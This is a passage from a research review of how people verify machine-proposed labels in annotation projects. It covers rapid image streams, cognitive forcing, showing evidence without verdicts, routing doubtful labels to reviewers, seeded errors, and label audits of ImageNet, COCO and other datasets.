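The rest of the evaluation also doesn't show how many errors the expert accepted. Mousavi and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.80 on 5,555 test images. But they report using Plud's process to label both the training and test images, so the expert's habitual mistakes could be in both sets and go unnoticed.

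Grouping saves less time when people have to do it themselves. Three participants who clustered 85 pictures by hand with *VisJSClassificator* took 8, 42 and 56 minutes, compared with 6, 19 and 35 minutes using a standard tool that showed one picture at a time. The second participant started with the clustering tool and the third with the standard one, so practice can't explain why both were slower with clusters. In grouped selection, the model does the sorting, which saves annotators this work but means they start from the model's grouping.

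### Images too fast to judge perfectly

A group can also be a rapid sequence. Krishna and colleagues showed workers a stream of 100 images at a tenth of a second each. The instructions asked workers to press the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog, and warned that they would miss some. Workers must press the key for each dog, and an image with no press counts as "not a dog", so the design rejects by default.

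The image of the dog has disappeared by the time a worker presses the key. In a preliminary test with coloured dots, workers took an average of 378 milliseconds to react to the target, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds. If a worker presses the key one second into the stream, the dog was probably in the image that appeared at about 0.6 seconds, but it could have been in the one just before or after.

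The researchers resolve this by showing the same images to several workers, each in a different random order. For every press, they give some credit to each image that appeared shortly before, following a bell curve centred on the usual delay. The dog collects credit from most workers. Its neighbours collect credit by accident from one worker, but they are next to different images in everyone else's stream. In simplified form, the score of image *i* is

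score(*i*) = prior(*i*) × Σ *P*(key presses of worker *w* | *i* is a dog),

where the sum runs over all workers. The prior is the probability, before anyone has pressed a key, that the image shows a dog. It can be the same for every image or come from a classifier. The project then keeps all images whose score passes a threshold.

A classifier's label can therefore influence the result without the workers seeing it, so they can't defer to it. The project decides how much weight the classifier gets instead of leaving that to each worker's trust. The final labels still depend partly on the classifier, so they would be a poor test of it.

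In their main experiment, Krishna and colleagues used 10,000 images for each of three concepts, including 500 true examples of each. Five workers each spent a tenth of a second on an image, for a total of half a second. Three workers going at their own pace spent a total of 5.1 seconds per image, about ten times as long. Both groups were right about 97% of the images they kept, but the fast workers found only 81% of the true examples, compared with 96% for those going at their own pace. The gap was smaller for dogs (94% against 99%) than for people eating breakfast (74% against 89%). Using ten fast workers instead of five raised the share found to 96% but halved the speedup.

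If every image had carried the proposed label, the stream would have had an overcorrection rate of 19% and an undercorrection rate of only about 0.1%. The undercorrection rate is probably so low because 95% of the images did not show the concept and most of those were easy to dismiss. When people check images that a model has labelled as wolves, the wrong images are mainly ones the model mistook for wolves, which are probably harder to spot.

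### Looking for the wrong ones

Krishna and colleagues also asked workers to press the key when an image did *not* show a dog. At a tenth of a second per image, workers caught 31% of these images, compared with 94% when they looked for dogs. They reached 90% only when the researchers slowed the stream to half a second per image. The researchers' explanation is that people can spot a dog at a glance but have to scan the whole picture to be sure there isn't one.

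This is the best available evidence on whether annotators should select the right labels or the wrong ones, and it favours selecting the right ones. It applies mainly to people in a hurry, since workers found most of the targets once they had half a second. Annotators working on a grid have no time limit, but those who rush may lose more accuracy when looking for errors than when picking out wolves.

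When most of the labels are right, a fast stream contains many targets, and workers missed more of them because they couldn't press the key fast enough. At a tenth of a second per image, performance dropped when more than 35% of the images were targets. At half a second, it dropped when more than 85% were. People who search at their own pace instead miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect that *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) also describes for labelling work.

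If a model is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten images it labels "wolf" are targets. The stream would then have to run at half a second per image or slower. Five workers would need at least 2.5 seconds per image in total, and the tenfold saving would shrink to about twofold. Asking workers to pick out the wrong labels instead also leaves a twofold saving, because that stream has to run at half a second per image too.

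The method is better suited to finding members of a class that the model has put in another class, which grouped selection can't do. Wolves should be rare among the photographs labelled "husky", so workers could watch those photographs go by quickly and press a key for each wolf. But the method tends to miss unusual examples, and a wolf that a model has mistaken for a husky is quite likely to be unusual. In the image experiment, 72% of the true examples that it missed were atypical of their class, and the researchers expect it to find more Labradors than otterhounds.

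Krishna and colleagues extended the method to sorting 2,000 images into ten classes. Workers searched for the most common class first, and the images they found were left out of the search for the next class. This took 11,700 seconds of work instead of 102,000, but the share of images found fell from 95% to 83%. Early mistakes also matter more, because once workers have put an image in the wrong class, nobody sees it during the search for the right one.

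Working at this speed did not seem to exhaust people. On a standard questionnaire, 100 workers who used the stream rated their workload at 62.4 on average, and 100 who worked at their own pace rated theirs at 58.5. The difference was not significant. The workers labelled only short streams, so this doesn't show how they would feel after a full day.

### Images and text

A person can take in several photographs at once and notice the sheep among the wolves. A screen of twelve texts offers no such shortcut, because a sentence that doesn't belong looks much like the others until someone reads it. No experiment here compares grouped images with grouped text, but Krishna and colleagues timed single judgements of both:

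| Task | Seconds per item, own pace | Seconds per item, stream | Targets found, own pace | Targets found, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show the concept? | 1.7 | 0.1 | 96% | 81% |
| Is this tweet positive? | 4.25 | 0.25 | 97% | 84% |
| Is this word a synonym? | 6.23 | 0.6 | 94% | 86% |
| Is this article about the topic? | 14.33 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

The articles averaged 105 words, so workers in the stream had to get through more than 3,000 words a minute, which is faster than anyone reads. They must have been looking for telltale words. This works for topics such as "housing" or "gas", but it would work badly for judging whether an article supports a claim, since a single "not" can reverse the answer.

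Annotators therefore don't always need to read the full text, but when they do, the formula implies that grouping saves little time. An annotator who needs 14 seconds to judge an article shown alone will need nearly as long to judge it in a list of twelve, because even removing the click altogether would save only about one second.

If annotators suddenly finish lists of articles in half the time, they have therefore probably stopped reading some of them. With photographs, the same saving could mean that they have learned to take in the screen at a glance. Group approval is especially risky for text because an annotator can read the first two or three items, find them correct and approve the rest without reading them.

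Short, repetitive texts are a possible exception. Annotators in the experiment by Desmond and colleagues took about nine seconds per customer message when choosing among 21 categories. If a model grouped twelve messages under "Network Complaints", an annotator could keep one category in mind and skim for messages that didn't fit. But "I have no signal at home" and "I have a signal at home again" would end up in the same group, and a skimming reader could easily mistake the second for another complaint.

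Some images, like text, have to be checked one at a time. Sager and colleagues warn that a grid is unsuitable when the objects of interest are small, because the annotator can't recognise them in a thumbnail. An annotator looking for a distant traffic light in twelve street scenes has to search each scene separately. A project can test whether grouping suits its material by timing annotators on a few dozen items, first singly and then in groups. The items need to include enough known errors to show whether the faster method catches as many as the slower one.

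## Experiments on other ways to make people check

Grouped selection changes how annotators see machine labels and what happens if they do nothing. Other designs hide the machine's answer at first, replace it with evidence, or send people only the labels most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested these designs directly, but mostly in tasks other than annotation.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

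Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether deciding first keeps people from being swayed by an AI's suggestion. Their 150 participants in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case. Its ratings matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement. The others did the same two steps in the opposite order.

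In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. The people who judged first then saw the rating too and confirmed or changed their answers. Only 43% of their final answers were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34%.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", which would count as catching the error in an undercorrection rate.

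A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI's rating pointed to guilt, people who judged before seeing the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it. After both groups had seen the rating, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

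So if a project asks annotators to judge first, it should save that judgement and not invite them to revise it. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and having a third party settle disagreements. Annotators would then have to label everything without seeing the machine's labels. In the worked example, this took more than twice as long as selecting the correct photographs in groups, and settling disagreements would add more time. Most projects would have time to do this only for a test set or a sample.

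### Steps that force people to think

Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step added to interrupt quick, habitual answers. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tried three such steps on people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. People had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or choose whether to see it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations from the AI did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best.

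Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested whether forcing also works when people write text. They asked 34 IBM employees to answer eight questions about company policy, with a policy document and an AI's draft answer to help them. Four of the drafts were hallucinations, meaning plausible answers that the document didn't support. Each participant encountered one kind of forcing on half of the questions:

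- writing an answer before seeing the draft
- reading the document before seeing the question
- seeing highlights on the passages of the document that most resembled the draft.

The researchers scored the final answers on six yes/no criteria. Answers averaged 5.77 when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. Forcing did not significantly narrow that gap, but the experiment divided 34 people among three kinds of forcing, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

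People recognised most of the bad drafts. They used text from 13% of the hallucinated drafts and 92% of the sound ones. But some people added a bad draft to a correct answer. One participant told an employee that the corporate credit card was fine for a private hotel stay and then, in the same answer, that the booking should go on a personal card. Another participant wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the draft and adopted its unsupported claim. Agudo and colleagues observed the same change of mind.

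Contradictory answers like the one about the credit card can't occur on a grouped screen, because an annotator either selects a photograph or doesn't, but they could occur in tasks that allow several labels per item, such as marking the themes in a conversation.

Forcing may also make people less careful elsewhere. On questions without a forcing step, participants who sometimes had to write first used the AI's draft 61% of the time, compared with 42% for those who sometimes saw highlights. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were making up for the extra effort. They recommend forcing only when the AI isn't highly confident, which would save effort but wouldn't protect against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

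### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Showing annotators the information behind a machine's conclusion, but not the conclusion itself, can help them without giving them an answer to defer to. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, as part of research on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are.

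The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A second model searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this second model 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. They recruited a separate group of about 72 people for each of ten versions of the task, which differed in how much of the model's output people saw. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower.

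Unaided people judged 71.3% of these sentences correctly when the model's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. This was the only version that improved accuracy when the verdict was right without reducing it when the verdict was wrong.

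This may be partly because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a model can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference. Neither did a debate format, in which people read one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The debate was by far the longest text, so people may have ignored it.

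*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broader account of Google DeepMind's safety research, warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person. In the experiment, explanations with verdicts did lead to over-reliance, but people didn't always defer.

The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and people were significantly less accurate with the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than without help. A project that tests its interface on new annotators should therefore test it again once they have experience.

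### Marking the uncertain labels

Another way to help annotators is to show them where the model is most likely to be wrong. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, 120 people corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Half of the people saw the edges of each box colored by the model's uncertainty about their position, from blue for low uncertainty to red for high.

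The researchers measured quality by overlap, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The model's boxes overlapped with carefully redrawn ones by 86.9% on average. People working without colours raised this to 88.3%, and people working with colours raised it to 89.0%, so the colours made the improvement about 50% larger. The colours also cut the average time per image by 7.2%, from 26.7 seconds to 24.8, but this reduction was not significant in a stricter analysis. On easy images, the colours made no significant difference to quality or speed.

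The colours worked by changing which boxes people edited. Without colours, people edited low-uncertainty boxes more often than high-uncertainty ones, although the high-uncertainty boxes needed more correction. People who saw the colours edited high-uncertainty boxes more often than low-uncertainty ones, and they edited the most certain boxes less often than the group without colours did.

That reduction saves time when the model is right to be confident. But if the model is certain about a box in the wrong place, a blue edge makes people less likely to fix it. The same problem would arise if an interface marked class labels as certain.

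### Sending people only the doubtful labels

Some projects don't show people high-confidence labels. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, as an example of dividing work between people and machines according to how reliable the machine is likely to be. Jain and colleagues used this approach on their full set of 1,918 sentences. The model alone labeled 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of unaided people was correct for 80.6%. Using the people's vote only for the 280 doubtful sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people had seen the evidence.

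Practice may explain some of that last improvement, since the group with evidence included people from earlier rounds. In the final round, the same method reached 90.3% with experienced people who had no help. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain in a new project would probably be somewhat smaller.

Their figures show how much this method can miss. The model made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. That is a good return for reviewing 15% of the material. But the other 125 mistakes were in sentences that no person reviewed, and they made up three-quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy. In general,

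final error rate = (1 − *m*)*e* + *mh*,

where *m* is the share of labels that people review, *e* is the error rate among the labels they don't review, and *h* is the error rate after review among those they do. Here (1 − *m*)*e* was about 6.5%, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised accuracy above 93.5%.

Confident errors are also likely to follow a pattern, since a model that labels huskies as wolves with high confidence will never flag one for review. Projects can check for such errors by having people label a random sample of the confident items without seeing the model's labels. If they find no errors in 300 items, the error rate among confident labels is unlikely to be above 1%.

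In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels every item, a second model estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people relabel as many suspicious items as the budget allows. A model other than GPT-4o usually gave the best estimates, though GPT-4o did nearly as well when checking its own labels. On most of the test datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained on human labels, while the method saved up to 90% of the human work.

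Lin and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, so their results can't reveal whether reviewers accepted wrong labels or spoiled correct ones. But one of their rules for choosing items would help with confident errors. Instead of reviewing everything above a cut-off, a project can set each item's chance of review in proportion to its estimated probability of error:

chance of review = *B* × (estimated probability of error) / (sum of these probabilities over all items),

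where *B* is the number of reviews the budget allows. Suppose a project can review 120 of 1,200 photographs and the estimates also add up to 120. A label with an estimated 2% probability of error then has a 2% chance of review. If 600 labels have that estimate, people will see about 12 of them, which is few but better than none. The choice of rule had little effect on the method's overall efficiency, so this precaution costs little.

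Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether people need to see the machine's answer on doubtful cases. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. In the first experiment, 1,501 people saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were more accurate than the model when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate when the model was more certain than that. The second experiment, with about 2,000 people, compared five arrangements:

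| Who decides | What people see of GPT-4o's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three rough levels | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for the cases they get | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact estimate | 74.9% |

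GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%. Leaving the confident cases to the model improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Showing people the model's estimate on the doubtful cases added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. A project that sends people doubtful cases could therefore hide the machine label, with little loss of accuracy, to avoid swaying them.

People put in less effort when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. But their main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while making people respond properly to the model's estimates would add only 0.1. A design that makes people more suspicious of the model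 would not have helped these participants.

### Seeded errors, feedback and warnings

If people miss errors because errors are rare, a project can plant some to make errors more common. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested something similar on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous cells called blasts, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images they saw had known answers, and the app gave feedback on those. Blasts appeared in 20% of the images with feedback for some participants and in 50% for others.

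With the lower share, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and mistook 10–15% of the healthy cells for blasts. With the higher share, they missed fewer blasts but mistook more healthy cells for them. Part of this change may have come from seeing more blasts rather than from the feedback itself, since the share across all images rose from 20% to 30%. A project that seeds errors and gives feedback on them would change both the overall share and the feedback anyway.

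Adding more annotators can't replace this measure when people miss most of the rare cases. Epping and colleagues reanalysed earlier laboratory data in which only 10% of the cells were blasts and students missed 51% of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further. If each person independently misses 60% of the errors, three people voting by majority will miss 65%.

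The researchers also asked some participants for the probability that a cell was a blast. Averaging nine such answers missed fewer blasts than counting nine yes/no votes, which missed 28% when feedback matched the true share. They then used the images with known answers to correct the probabilities with the formula

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) + *β*,

where *q* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. The value of *α* makes answers more or less extreme, and *β* shifts them all up or down. Correcting each person's answers separately made individuals miss about 60% of the blasts. Correcting the group's averages as well reduced the group's misses to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%. Annotators would need more time to give a probability for each photograph than to click on it, so this suits difficult items better than routine ones.

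How much work seeding adds depends on how common the project wants errors to be. If 12 of 1,200 labels are wrong, planting 120 more errors raises the share from 1% to 10% and adds ten screens of 12 photographs. Raising it to 50% would take 1,176 planted errors and nearly double the work. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real mistakes. If annotators get feedback on sheep planted among photographs of wolves, they will learn to look for sheep but may keep accepting huskies as wolves.

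An easier method is to warn people that the system can make errors. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read such a warning checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly than those who had read only general information. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may do both.

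Warnings have failed in other experiments. Skitka warned students that their automated aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The DeepMind interface displayed warnings in several places that the model's verdict and reasoning could be wrong, but people still relied on it too much. Experience with errors may work better than warnings. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of industrial process control in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. But Beck and colleagues found no benefit from starting with three wrong figures, so encountering errors may not be enough. Practice screens with realistic errors, followed by the right answers, would at least show annotators which errors they missed.

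### Combining these measures with grouped selection

No experiment has combined any of these measures with grouped selection, but some would be easy to add. Seeding errors only requires adding photographs to the screen. After the annotator moves on, the software can show which seeded errors they selected.

Sending people only doubtful labels could also make grouped selection work better. In the DeepMind data, the model was wrong about 12% of all sentences but 40% of the doubtful ones. If every photograph on a screen were doubtful, errors would be common enough to keep annotators alert, and few screens would be entirely correct. Annotators would still need to check random samples of the confident labels, preferably blind.

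Showing people evidence without revealing the machine label is harder here, because the heading "Which of these show a wolf?" gives the label away. A project can still show reference photographs of wolves and huskies and leave out the model's reasoning and confidence. Coloured borders would be risky, because a blue one would encourage people to click without looking. A safer option would be to use the model's uncertainty to choose which photographs people see, but keep the uncertainty hidden from them.

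People can't judge a photograph before seeing its machine label on a grouped screen, but they can at the next step, when someone relabels the rejected photographs. The relabeler should see neither the machine label nor that someone rejected it. If their answer conflicts with other evidence, it should go to a third person; otherwise it should stand. The relabeler shouldn't be asked to reconsider, because Agudo and colleagues found that reconsidering made good first answers worse.

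A short delay before annotators can click would be a simple form of cognitive forcing. Three seconds per screen would add five minutes to the 100 screens in the worked example. We don't know whether people would use that time to look at the photographs.

### When a strong model makes human changes harmful

Checking improves a dataset only if people fix more labels than they spoil. Take a task with two possible labels, where rejecting one means choosing the other. If *p* is the share of machine labels that are wrong, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate, checking helps when

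*p*(1 − *u*) > (1 − *p*)*o*.

The annotator in the worked example misses 30% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct labels. When 6.7% of the labels are wrong, this annotator fixes as many labels as they spoil. With a model that is 99% accurate, they would fix 70 of 10,000 labels and spoil 495, reducing accuracy from 99% to about 95%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated this effect for a real model in the 2026 version of their paper. They combined their measurements of how people respond to a given probability with the estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, on 5,000 statements:

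| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing its estimate (predicted) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work (predicted) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people in that division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People slightly improved on GPT-4o's accuracy, but they would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's by more than three percentage points if they had the final say on every statement. Even the best division of work would gain almost nothing over the newer model alone. These predictions assume that people would treat a 90% estimate from the newer model as they treated one from the older model. The researchers also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes, and in 12 the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous, which would leave people even fewer real errors to fix.

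In grouped selection, relabelling can restore correct labels that the annotator rejected. It improves the dataset if the relabeller's error rate on the rejected photographs is lower than the share of rejected labels that were wrong. With the 90% accurate model, 84 of the 138 rejected labels are wrong, so relabelling helps if the relabeller mislabels fewer than about 61% of the rejected photographs. With a 99% accurate model and the same annotator, only about 8 of 68 rejected labels are wrong, and the limit falls to about 12%. Relabellers could easily exceed that, since the rejected photographs tend to be the confusing ones.

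The limit can also differ between classes in the same project. If the model labels 99% of the sheep and 80% of the wolves correctly, people may improve the wolf labels but make the sheep labels worse. The project's organizers could then have people check only a random sample of the sheep and spend the time saved on the wolves.

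## Evidence from datasets built by verification

In several large datasets, people checked labels instead of choosing them, and researchers later rechecked some of those labels. The dataset creators didn't randomly assign annotators to different tasks, so these datasets provide weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would. But they show which errors get through when a verification task runs at full scale.

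### ImageNet's selection task

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Its makers searched the web for each class and its synonyms, and also for these terms with the name of the broader class added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet". Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a description of one class, links to Wikipedia and a grid of the images found, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. The makers kept only the images that a convincing majority had selected.

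This is grouped selection with a search engine in place of the model.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, repeated this task on 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images, ten from each class. They took each image's ImageNet label and the top five guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 different labels per image. Workers then did the selection task for every one of those labels. The researchers counted the votes using a measure from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, whose test set came from repeating ImageNet's procedure:

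selection frequency = (workers who select the image under a label) / (workers who see the image under that label).

For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. For more than 70%, they selected another label at least half as often. Some of these extra labels were correct, because more than a fifth of the images contained objects from several classes. But even when workers saw only one object in an image, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it.

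Suppose 70% of workers would select a photograph of a husky under "wolf" and 90% would select it under "husky". If an image needs 60% of the votes, the photograph enters the dataset under whichever search term returned it. The workers could have identified "husky" as the better label, but their task didn't include comparing the two labels. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the quality of ImageNet's labels may depend largely on the search engines.

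They blame the leading question and workers not knowing which other classes existed. Someone who doesn't know that ImageNet includes 24 breeds of terrier has no reason to look for the details that distinguish them. Some class descriptions were also confusing. For example, "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" had overlapping Wikipedia links.

The 40% figure may be slightly too high. ImageNet's labels had already passed one vote, so a low score from a few new workers is more likely to be due to chance than it would be for a label that had never passed a vote. This bias is probably small, because the results changed little when the researchers varied the number of workers.

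ImageNet used both rejection by default and majority voting, and many doubtful labels still got through. We can't calculate an undercorrection rate from this, because the dataset contains only the images that workers kept. Suppose 12% of the labels they kept are wrong, and they never rejected a correct image. If half of the search results were wrong, workers must have accepted 14% of the wrong ones. If only a fifth were wrong, they must have accepted 55%. We therefore can't tell how carefully workers checked without knowing how many of the search results were wrong.

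### Showing an alternative label

Tsipras and colleagues also tried a task that let workers compare labels. New workers saw all of an image's most frequently selected labels together, picked one for each object, and identified the main object. They chose far fewer labels than workers who had judged each label alone.

Part of that drop comes from the rule that each worker could give an object only one label. But the researchers counted every label that at least two workers chose for the main object, so a confused group could still have produced several. The comparison seems to have resolved some real confusion too. Even so, the workers' choice matched ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the images.

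Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten well-known test sets for *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program flagged labels to which a model gave a low probability compared with another class. Five workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Workers could choose the existing label, the model's alternative, both or neither, and the page displayed clear examples of both classes. The researchers counted the existing label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it alone.

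| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged labels checked | 5,440 | 275 | 2,235 | 1,310 |
| Existing label kept | 2,524 | 221 | 1,650 | 585 |
| Majority for the alternative | 1,428 | 18 | 318 | 173 |
| Majority for both | 597 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Majority for neither | 293 | 4 | 37 | – |
| No majority | 598 | 32 | 210 | 552 |

Workers often rejected the model's suggestion, keeping the existing label for 80% of the flagged images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Seeing two candidate labels may have kept either one from looking like the expected answer, but the audit had no group that saw only one, so it doesn't measure how much the second label helped.

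The table also shows how much an error count depends on what counts as an error. The audit found 2,916 errors in ImageNet, or 5.8% of its 50,000 validation images. In 597 of those cases, most workers said that both labels were present, so the original workers had been right to select the image. Leaving these out reduces the error rate to 4.6%. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, three-quarters of the "errors" were reviews on which the five workers reached no majority. However, workers checked only the labels that the program flagged as suspicious, so the audit missed any other errors.

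The errors were regular enough for models to learn. On the mislabelled images, larger models gave the original wrong label more often than smaller models did, and the corrected label less often. The full ImageNet test had too few mislabelled images to change the ranking of models, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate that a small model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled images rose by six percentage points.

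Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new ImageNet labels with a more careful procedure and found that the best models' predictions matched them better than the original labels did. In the audit by Tsipras and colleagues, workers selected the best models' predictions almost as often as ImageNet's own labels, even though some of those predictions were probably wrong. A high acceptance rate from non-experts is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's labels are right.

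### Which model makes the proposals

Even perfect checkers can produce a biased dataset, because they see only what the model proposes. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with COCO's captions, which researchers use to test whether programs can match text with photographs. The original test accepts only one photograph for each caption, although "A man on a court swinging a tennis racket" could describe many.

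Checking about 1,300 captions and 1,300 photographs against the full test collection would have taken some 40 million judgements. Instead, the researchers took the five best matches from each of five models for every caption and photograph, and 970 workers judged 43,200 of the resulting pairs. Each batch of 20 included one pair known to match and one known not to, and the researchers reviewed a batch by hand if the worker got either wrong. Workers chose from four answers, ranging from "100% YES" to "100% NO". The researchers left out "Not sure" so that nobody could choose it every time.

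Workers accepted 21,995 pairs, or 51%. After the researchers added matches from an earlier project, captions had an average of 8.5 matching photographs instead of one.

The five models mostly proposed different pairs. A model's top-ranked match was usually outside the others' top three. For example, if ten photographs fit a caption, model A might find five and model B the other five. If people check only A's proposals, they will correctly approve all five. A will then score 100% on the finished test and B will score zero, although both models did equally well.

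Chun and colleagues found that they could change the ranking of the tested models by changing which model proposed the matches. Using several models reduced this bias. The earlier project had taken its proposals from a single language-based method, and its dataset included less than a quarter of the matches that workers approved in the new one. That comparison slightly favors the new dataset because it counts only matches that at least one of the five models had proposed.

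Similarly, grouped selection loses wolves that the model calls huskies. In a test set, this unfairly favors the model that made the proposals and others that resemble it.

### Confirming a class or choosing one

Unlike ImageNet's audits, the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues has a group of people who labelled the same images without a proposed label. Its main aim was to find every object in four collections: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain general photographs, and Cityscapes and KITTI, which contain street scenes. Annotators first marked every possible object of a given class with a point, and others drew a box around each one. Eleven annotators then saw the box and a question such as "Is the object in the box a cup?" They could click "cup", which was listed first, or choose another class or "can't solve".

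The proposed class was the one a person, not a model, had chosen when marking the object, so trust in machines can't explain any tendency of annotators to confirm it too readily.

To measure this bias, the researchers drew 1,000 objects at random from each collection, and from each of COCO's 11 groups of classes. Eleven people classified each object without seeing a proposed class. The researchers shuffled objects of all classes together so that annotators had to keep switching between answers and couldn't fall into a habit of confirming. The table gives the average share of votes for the class that the standard task had proposed. Its last column shows the result of a correction explained below.

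| | No proposal | With proposal | Difference (points) | With proposal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 | 87.1% |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 | 87.7% |
| COCO, animals | 78.4% | 82.9% | +4.5 | 81.9% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 | 88.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 | 87.7% |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 | 84.5% |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 | 80.6% |

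Showing annotators the proposed class made the most difference where people disagreed most without it. Unaided annotators gave 27% of their votes on kitchen objects to something other than the proposed class, and seeing the proposal cut that share by almost two-thirds. Disagreement doesn't fully predict the bias, though, since animals had nearly as much of it as accessories, but the proposal had less than a third of the effect on them.

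The shuffled task took about twice as long, which Penquitt and colleagues consider too costly at scale. A standard answer took between 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, depending on the collection. Doubling that for all 56,067 boxes in COCO, with eleven answers each, would have added about 390 hours to a project with a budget of 5,000 hours. Most projects could still afford to measure the bias on a sample, even if they can't afford to avoid it by using the shuffled task throughout. A sample of 1,000 objects needs 11,000 answers, which at four seconds each is about 12 hours of work, or €55 at the project's rate of €4.50 an hour.

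The shuffled task changed two things at once by removing the proposal and mixing the classes. Annotators might have over-confirmed cups because they saw "cup" proposed, or because they had just confirmed a long run of cups. The researchers mention both explanations. If long runs of one class cause the bias, grouped selection could make it worse, because it sorts photographs by machine label. A task that showed proposals in shuffled order would separate the two causes, but the study didn't include one.

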